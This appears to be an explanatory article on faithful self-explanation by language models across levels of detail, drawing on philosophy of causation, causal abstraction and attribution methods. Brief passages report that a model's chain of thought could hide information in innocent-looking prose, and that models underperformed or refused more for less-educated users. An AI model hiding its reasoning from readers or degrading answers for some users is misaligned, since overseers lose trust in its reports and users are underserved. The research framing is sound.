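# Can language models explain the same decision faithfully at several levels of abstraction?

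## What it means to explain one decision at several levels

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text and answers requests in ordinary language. People use these models to make or support decisions, such as whether a radiology report indicates disease or whether a bank should approve a loan. Anyone who receives such a decision can ask the model for its reasons. A *self-explanation* is the model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer or took an action.

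Self-explanations are unusually easy to adjust. Many older tools produce a *feature attribution*, a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output, and every reader gets the same scores. A language model can give its reasons in a sentence or a page, to a patient or a cardiologist. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) see this as a way to reach people without technical training, since a model can change the terminology, phrasing and amount of detail to suit them. But the model writes each explanation as new text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the short and long versions give the same reasons, or that either gives the reasons that produced the answer.

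### Faithful, plausible and correct

An explanation is *faithful* when it accurately conveys the factors that produced the decision. It is *plausible* when it sounds convincing to people, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) stress this distinction because many researchers were confusing the two. They give the example of a judge who consults a program that predicts reoffending and assumes that a convincing explanation of the prediction describes the program's real reasoning. They argue that asking people to rate explanations does not solve the problem, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

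Better decisions by users are also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task by trusting the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

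A faithful account can also report bad reasons. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease because the record came from a particular hospital. An account that gives the hospital as the reason is faithful, even though the reason is poor and even if the diagnosis is wrong. A doctor checking the model needs to see that account most. Plausibility, by contrast, depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson where a doctor sees flawed reasoning.

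Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation approximates the process it describes and so loses information. One sentence loses far more than a page, and if losing information were enough to make an explanation unfaithful, no short explanation could be faithful.

### Before and after the answer

A model can write out its reasoning and then answer, which researchers call *explain-then-predict*, or answer first and then explain, which they call *predict-then-explain*. The reasoning text written before the answer is a *chain of thought*.

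*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) separates two kinds of faithfulness that earlier work tended to mix. An explanation has *explanatory faithfulness* if it reflects the model's decision process. It has *causal faithfulness* if the answer also depends on the written reasoning, so that editing or deleting steps can change the answer. An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it and so cannot be causally faithful, but it may still accurately describe how the model reached the answer, as *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) notes.

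Even when a model's answer depends causally on the text it writes first, that text may not be informative. Siegel and colleagues (2024) raise the possibility that a model could come to use words differently from people, either because meanings drift gradually or because training pressure favors hiding information in innocent-looking prose. The text would then mislead anyone who read it in the ordinary way. The answer may also depend only weakly on the text, since capable models can do many tasks without writing anything down.

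When a model gives several accounts of one decision, most of them can be judged only on explanatory faithfulness. Suppose a model reasons at length, answers, and then writes a sentence for a patient and a page for a doctor. The answer may depend on the reasoning, but it cannot depend on the sentence or the page, because the model wrote them afterwards, so they can succeed only as descriptions of how it reached the answer.

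### Three meanings of "level"

Someone who asks for a simpler explanation may want fewer words, easier words or broader concepts. An explanation's *level of detail* is how much it says, from one sentence to a full account. Its *level of abstraction* is how coarse its concepts are; for example, "poor heart function" is coarser than a list of test values. Both are separate from the expertise of the intended reader.

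Proposals for layered explanations often tie together an explanation's length, its coarseness and the reader's expertise. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) suggest coarse explanations for everyone, including regulators, and fine ones about weights and activations (the model's internal numbers) for developers. Domain experts would get an explanation that moves from coarse to fine. A doctor would first read that the model found a pneumonia-like pattern in the fever, cough and chest X-ray, and then that it had focused on a 2 cm opacity in the right lower lung and on the phrase "new infiltrate" in the report. This is reasonable advice about what to show first, but as a definition of levels it obscures the fact that length, expertise and coarseness can vary independently.

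In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) found that the length of an explanation is only loosely related to its difficulty. They took predictions of diabetes and stroke from a conventional classifier, fixed a feature attribution for each prediction, and had language models retell it for different readers. The clinicians' version averaged about 151 words and needed some 17 years of schooling by a standard readability formula. The patients' version was slightly longer, at about 162 words, but needed only 12. A rival system that writes one generic text for everybody averaged only 38 words, yet its readability score was above 15, making it harder to read than the patients' version.

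An explanation's coarseness is also independent of how technical its language is. "His heart is short of blood during exercise" and "the findings suggest exercise-induced myocardial ischemia" are about equally coarse, but only the first suits a lay reader. A statement can also be both fine-grained and plain, such as "His blood pressure was 118 over 76."

A model asked to explain something at a particular reader's level may not write at that level. In experiments with *ELI-Why* (2025), a collection of 13,400 questions such as why leaves change color, the older model GPT-4 wrote explanations that matched the intended educational background only half the time. Those explanations were about the world, not a model's own decisions, but most people would use the same instruction ("explain this to a high-school student") to ask a model for a simpler explanation of its own decision.

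### A running example

The following case is invented, but its setting comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which illustrates faithfulness with two patients whose records differ only in age. The model's answer about heart disease differs between them, so a faithful explanation should mention age.

A model reads the record of a 62-year-old man and judges that he has heart disease. Suppose that testing the model on changed versions of the record, called *counterfactuals*, has shown exactly what drove its answer. Two findings from an exercise test decided it: chest pain on exertion and a flat ST segment (a stretch of the heart tracing that doctors inspect for signs of poor blood supply). If either finding is missing, the model answers no. The man's age counts slightly toward the diagnosis, his normal cholesterol and blood pressure count slightly against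 it, and his blood sugar makes no difference.

| Account | Faithful set | Set that goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | He probably has heart disease, because his heart shows signs of poor blood supply during exercise. | He probably has heart disease, because of his age. |
| One paragraph | Two exercise findings decide the matter: chest pain on exertion and a flat ST segment. If either were missing, the answer would be no. His age adds a little weight. Normal cholesterol and blood pressure count slightly against the diagnosis. | Chest pain on exertion, a flat ST segment and his cholesterol all point to heart disease. His age adds a little weight. |
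| Feature by feature | Chest pain on exertion: strongly for. Flat ST segment: strongly for. Age 62: slightly for. Normal cholesterol: slightly against. Normal blood pressure: slightly against. Normal blood sugar: no effect. | The same six entries, and one more. Father's heart attack at 50: strongly for. |

The faulty sentence is true, since age did contribute, but it omits the findings that decided the case. To notice the omission, a checker has to know what most influenced the model's decision.

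The error in the faulty paragraph is *distortion*, because cholesterol is in the record and did influence the answer, but in the opposite direction to the one stated. The claim itself needs correcting, and adding detail will not help. Musicco and colleagues report a real case. A draft for a patient listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a positive stroke prediction, although both had pushed the classifier the other way. A second language model that reviews the drafts sent it back, but the problem persisted in the finished texts. The researchers used another model to extract the direction each text gave for each factor, then compared these directions with the original attribution. Agreement was essentially perfect for the clinicians' version and about 0.70 for the patients' version. Some of that shortfall could come from the extraction, but patient texts from a simpler system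 scored 0.99 under the same procedure. Because the study concerns language models retelling another program's decision, it is evidence about the risks of rewording and only indirectly about how models explain their own decisions.

The seventh entry in the faulty list is an *invention*, because the record contains no family history. An invented fact about the input is easier to catch than an invented reasoning step or any of the other failures, because anyone with the record can check it without knowing anything about the model.

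*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), a study of a music recommender, provides two terms for classifying these failures. *Soundness* is the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and *completeness* is the extent to which the explanation covers the whole system ("the whole truth"). An explanation is less complete if it describes only some of the listeners whose tastes shaped a recommendation, and less sound if it replaces the recommender's actual calculation with a few simple rules. Omission therefore reduces completeness, while distortion and invention reduce soundness. Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) repeats three principles from Kulesza's group: be sound, be complete, and don't overwhelm. The last two conflict, so a short explanation gives up some completeness,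 but brevity doesn't justify giving up soundness.

### Four conditions for success

A set of accounts at different levels explains one decision successfully if it meets four conditions:

1. All the accounts concern the same decision.
2. Each account is accurate at its own grain.
3. No account contradicts another.
4. What a short account omits would not mislead its reader about the decision.

It is hard to ensure that several explanations are about the same decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that asking for an explanation may change the model's decision, and that the same request can produce different answers on different runs. The answer can also depend on who is asking. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports that three models of that period, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude, answered less accurately on one test when the user appeared to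 be less educated. Claude also refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users who were not native English speakers. If a layperson and an expert ask the same question separately, the model may give them different answers and so explain a different decision to each.

The obvious safeguard is to settle the answer before requesting any account of it. Musicco and colleagues start each version from the same unalterable record of the prediction and its attribution. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) similarly recommends linking the views for engineers, decision-makers and the public to shared evidence. However, self-explanations written after the answer is settled cannot be causally faithful.

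A coarse explanation is accurate at its own grain if the claims it does make are correct. "Poor blood supply during exercise" names no measurement, but it groups together the two findings that decided the case. "Poor general health" is just as coarse but is wrong, because normal cholesterol and blood pressure counted toward the opposite decision. Causal abstraction, a formal relation between a simple causal model and a detailed one, is one way to make this idea exact. A detailed explanation can be complete but uninformative. Siegel and colleagues observed in 2024 that an explanation that repeats the whole input mentions every factor that mattered but doesn't show which ones did.

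Contradictions may be open or implied. In the faulty set, the contradiction over cholesterol is open, because it supports the diagnosis in the paragraph but counts against it in the list. The contradiction over age is implied. The sentence about age suggests that a man of 35 with the same test results would get a different answer, while the paragraph suggests that he would not. For *agreement between levels*, the accounts must therefore give compatible causes and support the same predictions. A contradiction proves that at least one account is wrong, but not which one. Agreement does not prove that any of them is right, because all three could wrongly cite the father's heart attack.

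Omissions need a different test, since every short account has them. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) warn in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* that people may infer incorrect information that an explanation never conveyed. The test should therefore consider what the reader goes on to believe. By Mayne and colleagues' standard, a faithful explanation should help its reader predict the model's answers to similar cases. An explanation's *simulatability* is how well an observer can make these predictions after reading it. Someone who has read the faithful sentence will correctly expect the answer to change if the exercise test comes back normal. They won't know what cholesterol did, but they haven't been misled about it. The sentence about age leads its reader to expect the same diagnosis for a 62-year-old with a normal exercise test, but the model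 would answer no.

How much a short account can safely omit also depends on who reads it. A cardiologist who reads "poor blood supply during exercise" will infer that an exercise test gave abnormal results, while a patient may infer that exercise caused the disease.

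## When a simpler explanation is still faithful

To tell harmless omissions from misleading ones, we need a standard for how much detail an explanation should include. Philosophers of science have argued over such standards since the 1990s, often using the example of a pigeon. Theirs are conceptual arguments about explanation in general, not tests of language models. But a model's decision is an event with causes, so the same standards can apply to it.

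### The pigeon and the scarlet chip

In a 1992 example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a trainer teaches a pigeon to peck at anything red and nothing else. The pigeon sees a scarlet chip and pecks at it. "Because the chip was scarlet" and "because the chip was red" are both true, and the first contains more information about the chip, but most people find the second a better explanation. Someone who hears only the first may wrongly conclude that the pigeon would not have pecked at a crimson chip.

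The property that "red" has and "scarlet" lacks is usually called *proportionality*. It requires a description of the cause to contain just enough detail to account for the effect. The most discussed version comes from the philosopher James Woodward, who treats a cause as a *variable*, something that can take different values, and tests it with an *intervention*, which changes that variable from outside without disturbing anything else. A proportional explanation accurately describes when the effect would have been different and leaves out distinctions that don't affect it.

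Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, applies these two requirements to several descriptions of the chip. "Red or not red" meets both. "Scarlet or not scarlet" fails the first because the pigeon would still have pecked at a crimson chip, which is not scarlet. A chart listing every shade and its result is accurate but fails the second because it separates scarlet from crimson even though the pigeon pecks at both.

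Self-explanations can be too specific in the same way. In the heart disease example, normal blood pressure counted slightly against the diagnosis. If the model treats all normal readings alike but its explanation cites "a blood pressure of 118 over 76", a reader could reasonably think that 112 over 70 would have counted differently. "Normal blood pressure" gives less information about the patient but describes the model's behavior more accurately.

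### Does the rule pick the right level?

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality gives no reason to prefer "red" to "scarlet" when explaining why the pigeon pecks. The rule allows scarlet to be compared with cyan instead of with "not scarlet". The pigeon pecks at scarlet and does not peck at cyan, so each value of the cause goes with one value of the effect, and every statement involved is true. "Scarlet rather than cyan" therefore satisfies the rule just as well as "red rather than not red". The same can be done for any event by contrasting the exact circumstances with some other exact circumstances in which the event would not have happened.

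An obvious repair, which Franklin-Hall calls *exhaustivity*, is to require the explanation to cover all the circumstances in which the pigeon would or would not have pecked. This favors red over the scarlet and cyan pair, since the contrast between red and not red also covers crimson, green and purple, but it also favors explanations that are too broad. Suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain with a current. The most exhaustive explanation is then that the chip was red, or someone offered food, tickled the bird or switched on the current. This is true and covers every case, but it leaves open which of these things happened.

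In her second example, an ecologist explains a shortage of rabbits by a boom in the number of foxes. Under the repaired rule, the ecologist should instead cite "foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake", which no scientist would do. Franklin-Hall also considers requiring *stability*, which favors causes that work under many background conditions. She finds that this does not help, because one can write all the necessary background conditions into the description of the cause. The resulting description is even more unwieldy, yet it passes every test. She concludes that the theory needs some independent limit on which variables are allowed, such as accepting only "natural" properties or only things that people can manipulate.

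Explanations of models can also be too abstract. "The record fits the profile of a patient with heart disease" is true of every record for which the model answers yes. It is almost impossible to refute, and it doesn't tell a doctor what the model found in this particular record.

Blanchard replies that Franklin-Hall has misread what proportionality demands. He argues that the basic purpose of a causal explanation is to identify changes that would have altered the outcome, and that the sprawling explanation fails to do this. Someone who learns that the chip was red knows that a green chip would have prevented the pecking, but someone who learns only that either the chip was red or the bird was fed or tickled doesn't know what to change. He adds that the sprawling explanation would be a good answer to the different question of why pigeons peck in general. People ask language models both kinds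 of question, and a list of alternatives that answers "when do you diagnose heart disease?" may not answer "why did you diagnose it here?"

In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) reformulated proportionality in response to the criticisms. Blanchard reports that, under the new version, an explanation is better when it shows more of the pattern by which the effect depends on its causes, and superfluous distinctions are no longer banned. There was a counterexample to the ban. Suppose a quantity Y equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. It seems wrong to fault the explanation "Y was 6 because X was 3" for failing to mention 22.

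Under the revised rule, "scarlet rather than cyan" is still worse than "red", because it omits what happens with all other colors. But the full color chart and "red" now rank equally. It seems right to treat self-explanations the same way. Extra detail alone makes an account neither more nor less faithful, so a page and a sentence can be equally faithful if a reader would learn the same thing from both about what the decision depended on.

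### When finer facts stop mattering

The 2018 article also introduced *conditional irrelevance*, a more direct test of what an explanation can leave out. Woodward defines it at greater length in *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023), a set of workshop comments. When fine-grained and coarse facts both affect an outcome, the fine-grained facts are irrelevant given the coarse ones if, with the coarse facts held fixed, no compatible change in the fine-grained facts changes the outcome.

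The chip's shade matters, since changing it from scarlet to cyan stops the pecking. But as long as the chip stays red, changing its shade has no effect.

Woodward illustrates the idea with a flowing liquid, an example he takes from the philosopher Robert Batterman. Engineers describe its large-scale motion with equations for pressure, density and velocity. Once those quantities are fixed, the behavior of individual molecules makes no further difference to most questions about the flow. The molecules still matter, because a liquid with different forces between its molecules would flow differently. Pressure, density and velocity already reflect most of that influence, but the equations also need the liquid's viscosity, which depends on what the liquid is made of.

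Conditional irrelevance is thus a matter of degree, and it also depends on the question being asked. *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* uses thin gases as an example. The classical theory, which treats a gas as a collection of particles, explains much of their behavior without quantum mechanics, but it fails to explain their specific heat (the energy needed to warm a gas by one degree).

Whether a short account leaves out too much depends on what the reader wants to know about the decision, and the one-sentence account of the heart diagnosis is another example. When both exercise findings are present, changing the man's age or cholesterol does not change the model's answer from yes to no, so an explanation of that answer can omit both. But if the model also reports how confident it is, and the reader wants to know why, the same sentence may not be enough, because age and cholesterol may well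 affect that figure.

We can use the definition to confirm that a set of coarse facts is sufficient, but, as Woodward acknowledges, it provides no method for finding such a set.

### Causal abstraction

Computer scientists have developed a related idea into a formal test for *causal abstraction*, a relation in which a simpler causal model gives the same results as a detailed one under matching interventions. (A causal model here is a set of variables with rules for how they affect each other, not a language model.) Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, bring several competing definitions into one mathematical framework and note that researchers have not agreed on which definition suits which situation. A small invented example can show the core idea that the definitions share.

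1. **A low-level model.** A bank's program gives each loan applicant between 0 and 5 points for income (*a*), savings (*b*) and repayment history (*c*). It approves the loan if *a* + *b* + *c* is at least 10.
2. **A high-level model.** This has only two inputs, a finances score *S* and the repayment history *c*. It approves the loan if *S* + *c* is at least 10.
3. **A map from low to high.** *S* is the sum *a* + *b*. The repayment score and the decision carry over unchanged.
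4. **Matching interventions.** Setting *S* to 4 in the simple model matches any change to income and savings that makes them add up to 4, such as 4 and 0, or 2 and 2.
5. **The same result.** One can make a change in the detailed model and translate the outcome upward, or translate the applicant upward first and make the matching change in the simple model. Both routes must lead to the same decision, whatever the change.

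Let τ be the map, *L* the detailed model under some intervention, and *H* the simple model under the matching intervention. The simple model passes the test if τ(*L*(*x*)) = *H*(τ(*x*)) for every input *x*.

An applicant with scores of 4, 3 and 5 has a total of 12, so the program approves the loan. In the simple model *S* is 7, and 7 + 5 is also 12. If we lower *S* to 4, the simple model gives 4 + 5 = 9 and refuses. In the detailed model, five combinations of income and savings scores add up to 4, and each gives a total of 9 and a refusal. The test succeeds for every other value of *S* because the program uses income and savings only through their sum. An explanation that cites the applicant's "combined score for income and savings" therefore leaves out how the score is split between the two, but nothing that affects the decision.

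An explanation that cites the applicant's "stronger financial score", where the coarse variable *M* is instead the larger of the income and savings scores, is not faithful.

| Income *a* | Savings *b* | History *c* | Sum *S* | Larger score *M* | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 12 | Approve |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 9 | Refuse |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 9 | Refuse |

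The first two applicants have the same *M* and the same repayment history, but only one gets the loan. Setting *M* to 4 therefore has no single result in the detailed model, and no rule based on *M* and *c* can reproduce the program's decisions. The last two applicants have the same *S* and history, and get the same decision. "Your stronger financial score was 4" is true of the first applicant, but *M* fails the test because it groups cases that the program treats differently.

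Abstractions can also form a chain. A still simpler model could use only the total, *T* = *S* + *c*, and approve if *T* is at least 10. If each model in the chain exactly abstracts the one below it, the top model also abstracts the bottom one. Readers want nearly the same property from explanations at several levels. If a sentence correctly simplifies a paragraph and the paragraph correctly simplifies a page, the sentence should also correctly simplify the page. Researchers in automated planning go further and arrange many simplified models in a lattice.

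An explanation can pass the test and still be uninformative. A variable that equals "good enough" when the total is at least 10 and "not good enough" otherwise passes perfectly, but the explanation it gives is "we approved your loan because your application was good enough." This is Franklin-Hall's overshooting problem again. Causal abstraction can show that a coarse account is accurate, but someone still has to choose a useful level.

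For a language model, the low-level model would be the network itself, with its billions of internal numbers. Lorenz and Tull point out that researchers who study these networks know the low-level system completely, which gives them an advantage over scientists who study brains or the weather. They also suggest that an abstraction from a network to a readable causal model could provide a gold standard for interpretability.

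Self-explanations are written in prose, though, not as causal models, so someone has to decide what each phrase means before the test can be run. The same sentence can pass or fail depending on how its reader understands it. For example, "signs of poor blood supply during exercise" passes if it means both exercise findings together, but fails if it means at least one of them, because a patient with only one finding would get the answer no.

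Some explanations describe steps as well as causes. "The program first combined your income and savings, then added your repayment history" could be wrong about the order and still predict every decision correctly. Lorenz and Tull define a stricter relation, *component-level abstraction*, in which each mechanism in the simple model must correspond to some piece of the detailed one. An explanation needs something like this relation if it describes a model's reasoning step by step, but not if it only names the deciding factors.

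### Approximate fit

Few everyday explanations would pass an exact test. Suppose the bank's explanation is "your finances were strong and your repayment history was good", where "strong" means that income and savings add up to at least 5 and "good" means a repayment score of at least 4. The corresponding rule, which approves if both are true and otherwise refuses, is only approximately right. With scores from 0 to 5, there are 216 possible combinations, and the rule matches the program's decision for 190 of them. This share, 88%, is the rule's *degree of fit*.

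The rule is right in 88% of cases on average, but its errors are not spread evenly across repayment scores. It is right in all 36 cases where the repayment score is 5 and wrong in 10 of the 36 where it is 3. The explanation given to the applicant with scores of 4, 3 and 5 is therefore right for everyone with the same repayment score. But someone with 4, 4 and 3 has a total of 11 and gets the loan, although the rule predicts a refusal. The average also depends on who applies, and would be well above 88% if most applicants had excellent repayment histories.

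An average score for how faithful a system's short explanations are can mislead in the same way. An overseer reviewing one decision needs to know how well the explanation fits similar cases, and that fit may be far better or worse than the average.

Small errors can also build up from level to level. Suppose a sentence and a paragraph support different predictions in 5% of cases, and the paragraph and a page also do so in 5%. The sentence and the page may then differ in up to 10% of cases. Lorenz and Tull mention mathematical work on how such error bounds behave when abstractions are chained.

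### Leaving things out and saying false things

The sum *S* leaves out the split between income and savings, but everything it conveys is true. Other simplifications, called *idealizations*, state something strictly false because it helps people understand. For example, physics teachers describe a ball rolling down a slope without friction.

Adding the word "alone" can make a simpler explanation false. "Two exercise findings decided the diagnosis" loses some completeness, in the sense introduced earlier, because it leaves out the small effects of age, cholesterol and blood pressure. "The model based its diagnosis on two exercise findings alone" is unsound because those small effects were real.

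One argument for counting idealized explanations as faithful is that an explanation only has to get the dependencies right. *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* gives the example of a two-dimensional model of a three-dimensional object. Two dimensions are not an approximation of three, but the model correctly captures how one quantity depends on another, which is what it was built to explain. By this standard, the word "alone" doesn't make the explanation unfaithful for a reader who wants to know what would reverse the diagnosis, because changing the man's cholesterol would not reverse it.

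*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) summarizes the philosophical literature on idealization, which offers broader support. Philosophers in this literature disagree about what idealizations are, but agree that their value does not lie in accuracy. Idealizations help people see features that would otherwise be difficult or impossible to make out. If so, a falsehood in a simplified account is not enough reason to reject it.

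One objection is that a false explanation, even a helpful one, still misreports what the model computes. The literature on idealization is mostly about what scientists can learn about nature, and Oh and Jin insist on separating that from describing a model accurately. An idealization that helps people understand heart disease could still misdescribe the model that diagnoses it.

Another, more practical objection is that readers may not know what an idealization leaves out. Physics students know that slopes have friction and can allow for it, but a patient who reads "alone" has no way of knowing that cholesterol played a part. The small effect that an idealization sets to zero may also be what someone needs to check. If a regulator wanted to know whether the model used the patient's age, "two exercise findings alone" would give false reassurance, even though it leads to correct predictions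 about nearly every patient.

The case against calling an idealized explanation faithful is stronger when the reader cannot tell that it is idealized. A small change in wording can often fix this. Replacing "alone" with "almost entirely" makes the false statement true, and the bank's rule about strong finances and good history becomes accurate if the bank adds that it holds in most cases. An idealized explanation might reasonably count as faithful about the dependencies it gets right, provided the reader knows where it stops being true.

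### A limit on short and complete explanations

The explanations discussed so far are partly complete. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) consider explanations that are completely faithful in a very demanding sense. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold: the task is complex, the system performs it well, people can understand the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. Because "understandable" is hard to define mathematically, they replace it with "short", since nobody can understand an explanation that is too long to read.

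The theorem relates three quantities.

- **Expected log perplexity** measures how well the system performs. Suppose the system gives the correct output *y* for input *x* with probability *Q*(*y*|*x*). The log perplexity is then −log *Q*(*y*|*x*), averaged over the inputs and correct outputs that the system meets in use. Using logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits, and certainty gives 0. Lower is better.
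- **The length of a completely faithful explanation** is counted in bits. For a given input, the explanation must be a text from which a fixed computer program can work out the probability of every possible output, to any precision.
- **Expected conditional Kolmogorov complexity** measures how complex the task is. For one input and output, it is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* when given *x*. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A long random string has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string itself will print it.

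The theorem is that, up to small terms,

> expected log perplexity + expected explanation length ≥ expected conditional Kolmogorov complexity.

One of the small terms is a constant that does not depend on the system or the input, and the other grows only with the logarithm of the explanation's length.

The proof turns the explanation into part of a program. Given the input, a completely faithful explanation determines the probability of every output. A standard coding method then divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each output, with longer segments for more likely outputs. Any number inside a segment identifies its output, and longer segments need numbers with fewer digits. The number of digits needed is about the log perplexity, −log *Q*(*y*|*x*). The explanation and this number are enough to reconstruct the output, so together they form a program for it. By definition, no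 program for the output can be shorter than its Kolmogorov complexity. The logarithmic term accounts for the extra length needed to mark where the explanation ends and the number begins.

Suppose the correct output takes 10,000 bits to specify and the system's log perplexity for it is 2,000 bits. If we ignore the small terms, a completely faithful explanation needs at least 8,000 bits, or a little over 1,100 characters at seven bits each.

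The bound matters most when the output is complicated but the system can produce it reliably. Suppose a model recites *Hamlet* almost without fail when asked. Its log perplexity is close to zero, but even the shortest program that prints the play is long. An explanation that fixes the probability of every possible output must therefore contain something close to the whole play in compressed form. By contrast, if the correct output is a string of coin tosses, "every string is equally likely" is a short and completely faithful explanation.

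Suzuki and Wang state the result for explanations of one input at a time, then extend it to explanations of a whole system. An explanation that covers all inputs must be at least as long, up to a constant, as the longest one needed for any single input. The model's own code and parameters always provide a complete explanation of this kind, but nobody could read it. By Suzuki and Wang's figures, a fairly small model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. A person reading day and night at an ordinary speed would cover about 4 billion bits a year and need about 14 years to finish.

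None of this concerns the reasons for a particular decision. "It recited *Hamlet* because the user asked for it" is short and can be perfectly accurate about the cause, although nobody could reconstruct the play from it. Conversely, if the heart disease model answers "yes" with a probability of 93% and "no" with a probability of 7%, those two numbers are a completely faithful explanation by Suzuki and Wang's definition, but they include no reasons. The bound is also trivial for a yes-or-no decision, because a tiny program can print "yes". The theorem can be extended to what happens inside a system by counting its internal states as part of the output, but a completely faithful explanation must then reproduce those states too, which no ordinary explanation of a decision tries to do.

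The theorem does rule out a short text that captures everything a capable system might do on complex tasks. Explanations must therefore be selective, and Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should aim to explain the parts of a system's behavior that matter for a given use. They also argue that people who write rules for governing AI should assume that explanations will always be incomplete. They do not expect anyone to calculate the bound for a real system, because the complexity of a realistic task is practically impossible to compute. They present it as a hypothesis that such tasks are complex enough for the bound to matter.

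The theorem does not justify a short account that gives the wrong reasons. It also does not show how to compare two incomplete short accounts, such as the sentence that cites the exercise findings and the one that cites the man's age. Suzuki and Wang leave measuring partial faithfulness to future work.

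## Explanation methods that build the levels in

Researchers computed explanations at several levels before anyone could ask a language model for a shorter or simpler one. Their methods derive both the coarse and the fine account from a single source, such as a set of scores, a formal description of a task or a log of events. This guarantees that all the levels concern the same decision. Most of these methods explain small classifiers or planning programs, so they provide little evidence of how well language models explain themselves, but they do give a standard to compare self-explanations with.

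### Scoring phrases as well as words

Feature attributions usually score a text word by word, which works badly when words change each other's meaning. Suppose a program that classifies film reviews reads "not very good" and correctly labels it negative. The invented scores below show the program's output when it sees only some of the words. Each score is the probability of "negative" minus the probability of "positive", in percentage points.

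| Words the program sees | Probability of "negative" | Score for "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 50% | 0 |
| not | 70% | +40 |
| very | 50% | 0 |
| good | 10% | −80 |
| not very | 60% | +20 |
| very good | 5% | −90 |
| not very good | 90% | +80 |

The three single-word scores add up to −40, which suggests a positive review, and the score largest in magnitude has the wrong sign. The whole phrase scores +80, which matches the label. The more detailed account is therefore more misleading here, unless it also explains how the words combine.

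*Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) introduces *agglomerative contextual decomposition* (ACD), which builds a tree of phrases from the bottom up.

1. ACD scores each word by splitting the network's output into two parts, β for the contribution of that word and γ for everything else. It makes this split at every layer of the network, and the two parts always add up to the full output.
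2. It takes the highest-scoring words and extends each by one neighboring word.
3. It ranks the longer phrases by their *interaction*, meaning how much the added word changed the score, and adds the top ones to the tree.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the tree covers the whole text.

In the finished tree, "very" strengthens "good" into the very positive "very good", and "not" then turns the whole phrase negative.

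Such a tree can show where a classifier went wrong. Singh and colleagues examined a mixed review that their network had wrongly labeled positive. The tree correctly scored a phrase praising the cast as positive and a phrase calling the film ordinary as negative. The error appeared only where the two phrases joined, so the network had apparently learned a false rule for combining them, which a list of word scores could not have revealed. Singh and colleagues also report that people could use the trees to pick the more accurate of two networks, one of which the researchers had damaged by scrambling some of its weights.

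*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) introduces HEDGE, a method that builds the tree from the top down. HEDGE starts with the whole text and repeatedly cuts it where the two sides interact least. For the first cut, the interaction is the output for the whole text, minus the output for each side alone, plus the output for no words. With the figures in the table, a cut after "not" gives 90 − 70 − 5 + 50 = 65, and a cut after "very" gives 90 − 60 − 10 + 50 = 70. HEDGE therefore cuts after "not" and keeps "very good" together. For later cuts, it averages the same calculation over combinations of nearby phrases. Chen and colleagues also tried merging phrases from the bottom up with the same measure, but this worked less well.

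HEDGE needs only a classifier's outputs, while ACD needs access to its layers. To test HEDGE, Chen and colleagues deleted the words it scored highest and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell. With the language model BERT and a set of short reviews of films, the average fall was 0.479, compared with 0.464 when they scored words by removing them one at a time. This test uses only the single words at the bottom of the tree, so they devised a separate test for phrases. It shuffles the words inside a phrase to see whether the prediction depends on their order.

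Neither method guarantees that the phrases will make sense to a reader. For the negative review "a waste of good performance", HEDGE chose "waste of good" as the most important phrase. This grouping may well reflect how the classifier combined the words, but a person wouldn't divide the sentence that way.

### MExGen

A classifier outputs a probability that can rise or fall, but a language model asked to summarize an article outputs text, and the article may also be too long to test word by word. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with MExGen, which scores parts of a document by their influence on a summary of it or on an answer to a question about it.

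MExGen first turns text into a number. It removes part of the document and measures how far the model departs from its original output. If the model's probabilities are available, the measure is

> *S*(*x*) = (1/ℓ) × the sum of log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x* and the earlier tokens of *y*),

where *x* is the altered document, *y* is the original output and ℓ is its length in tokens (words or pieces of words). In other words, *S* is high if the model would still readily write the same thing. Many commercial models return only text. MExGen then has the model write a new output and uses a smaller language model to judge how similar it is to the old one.

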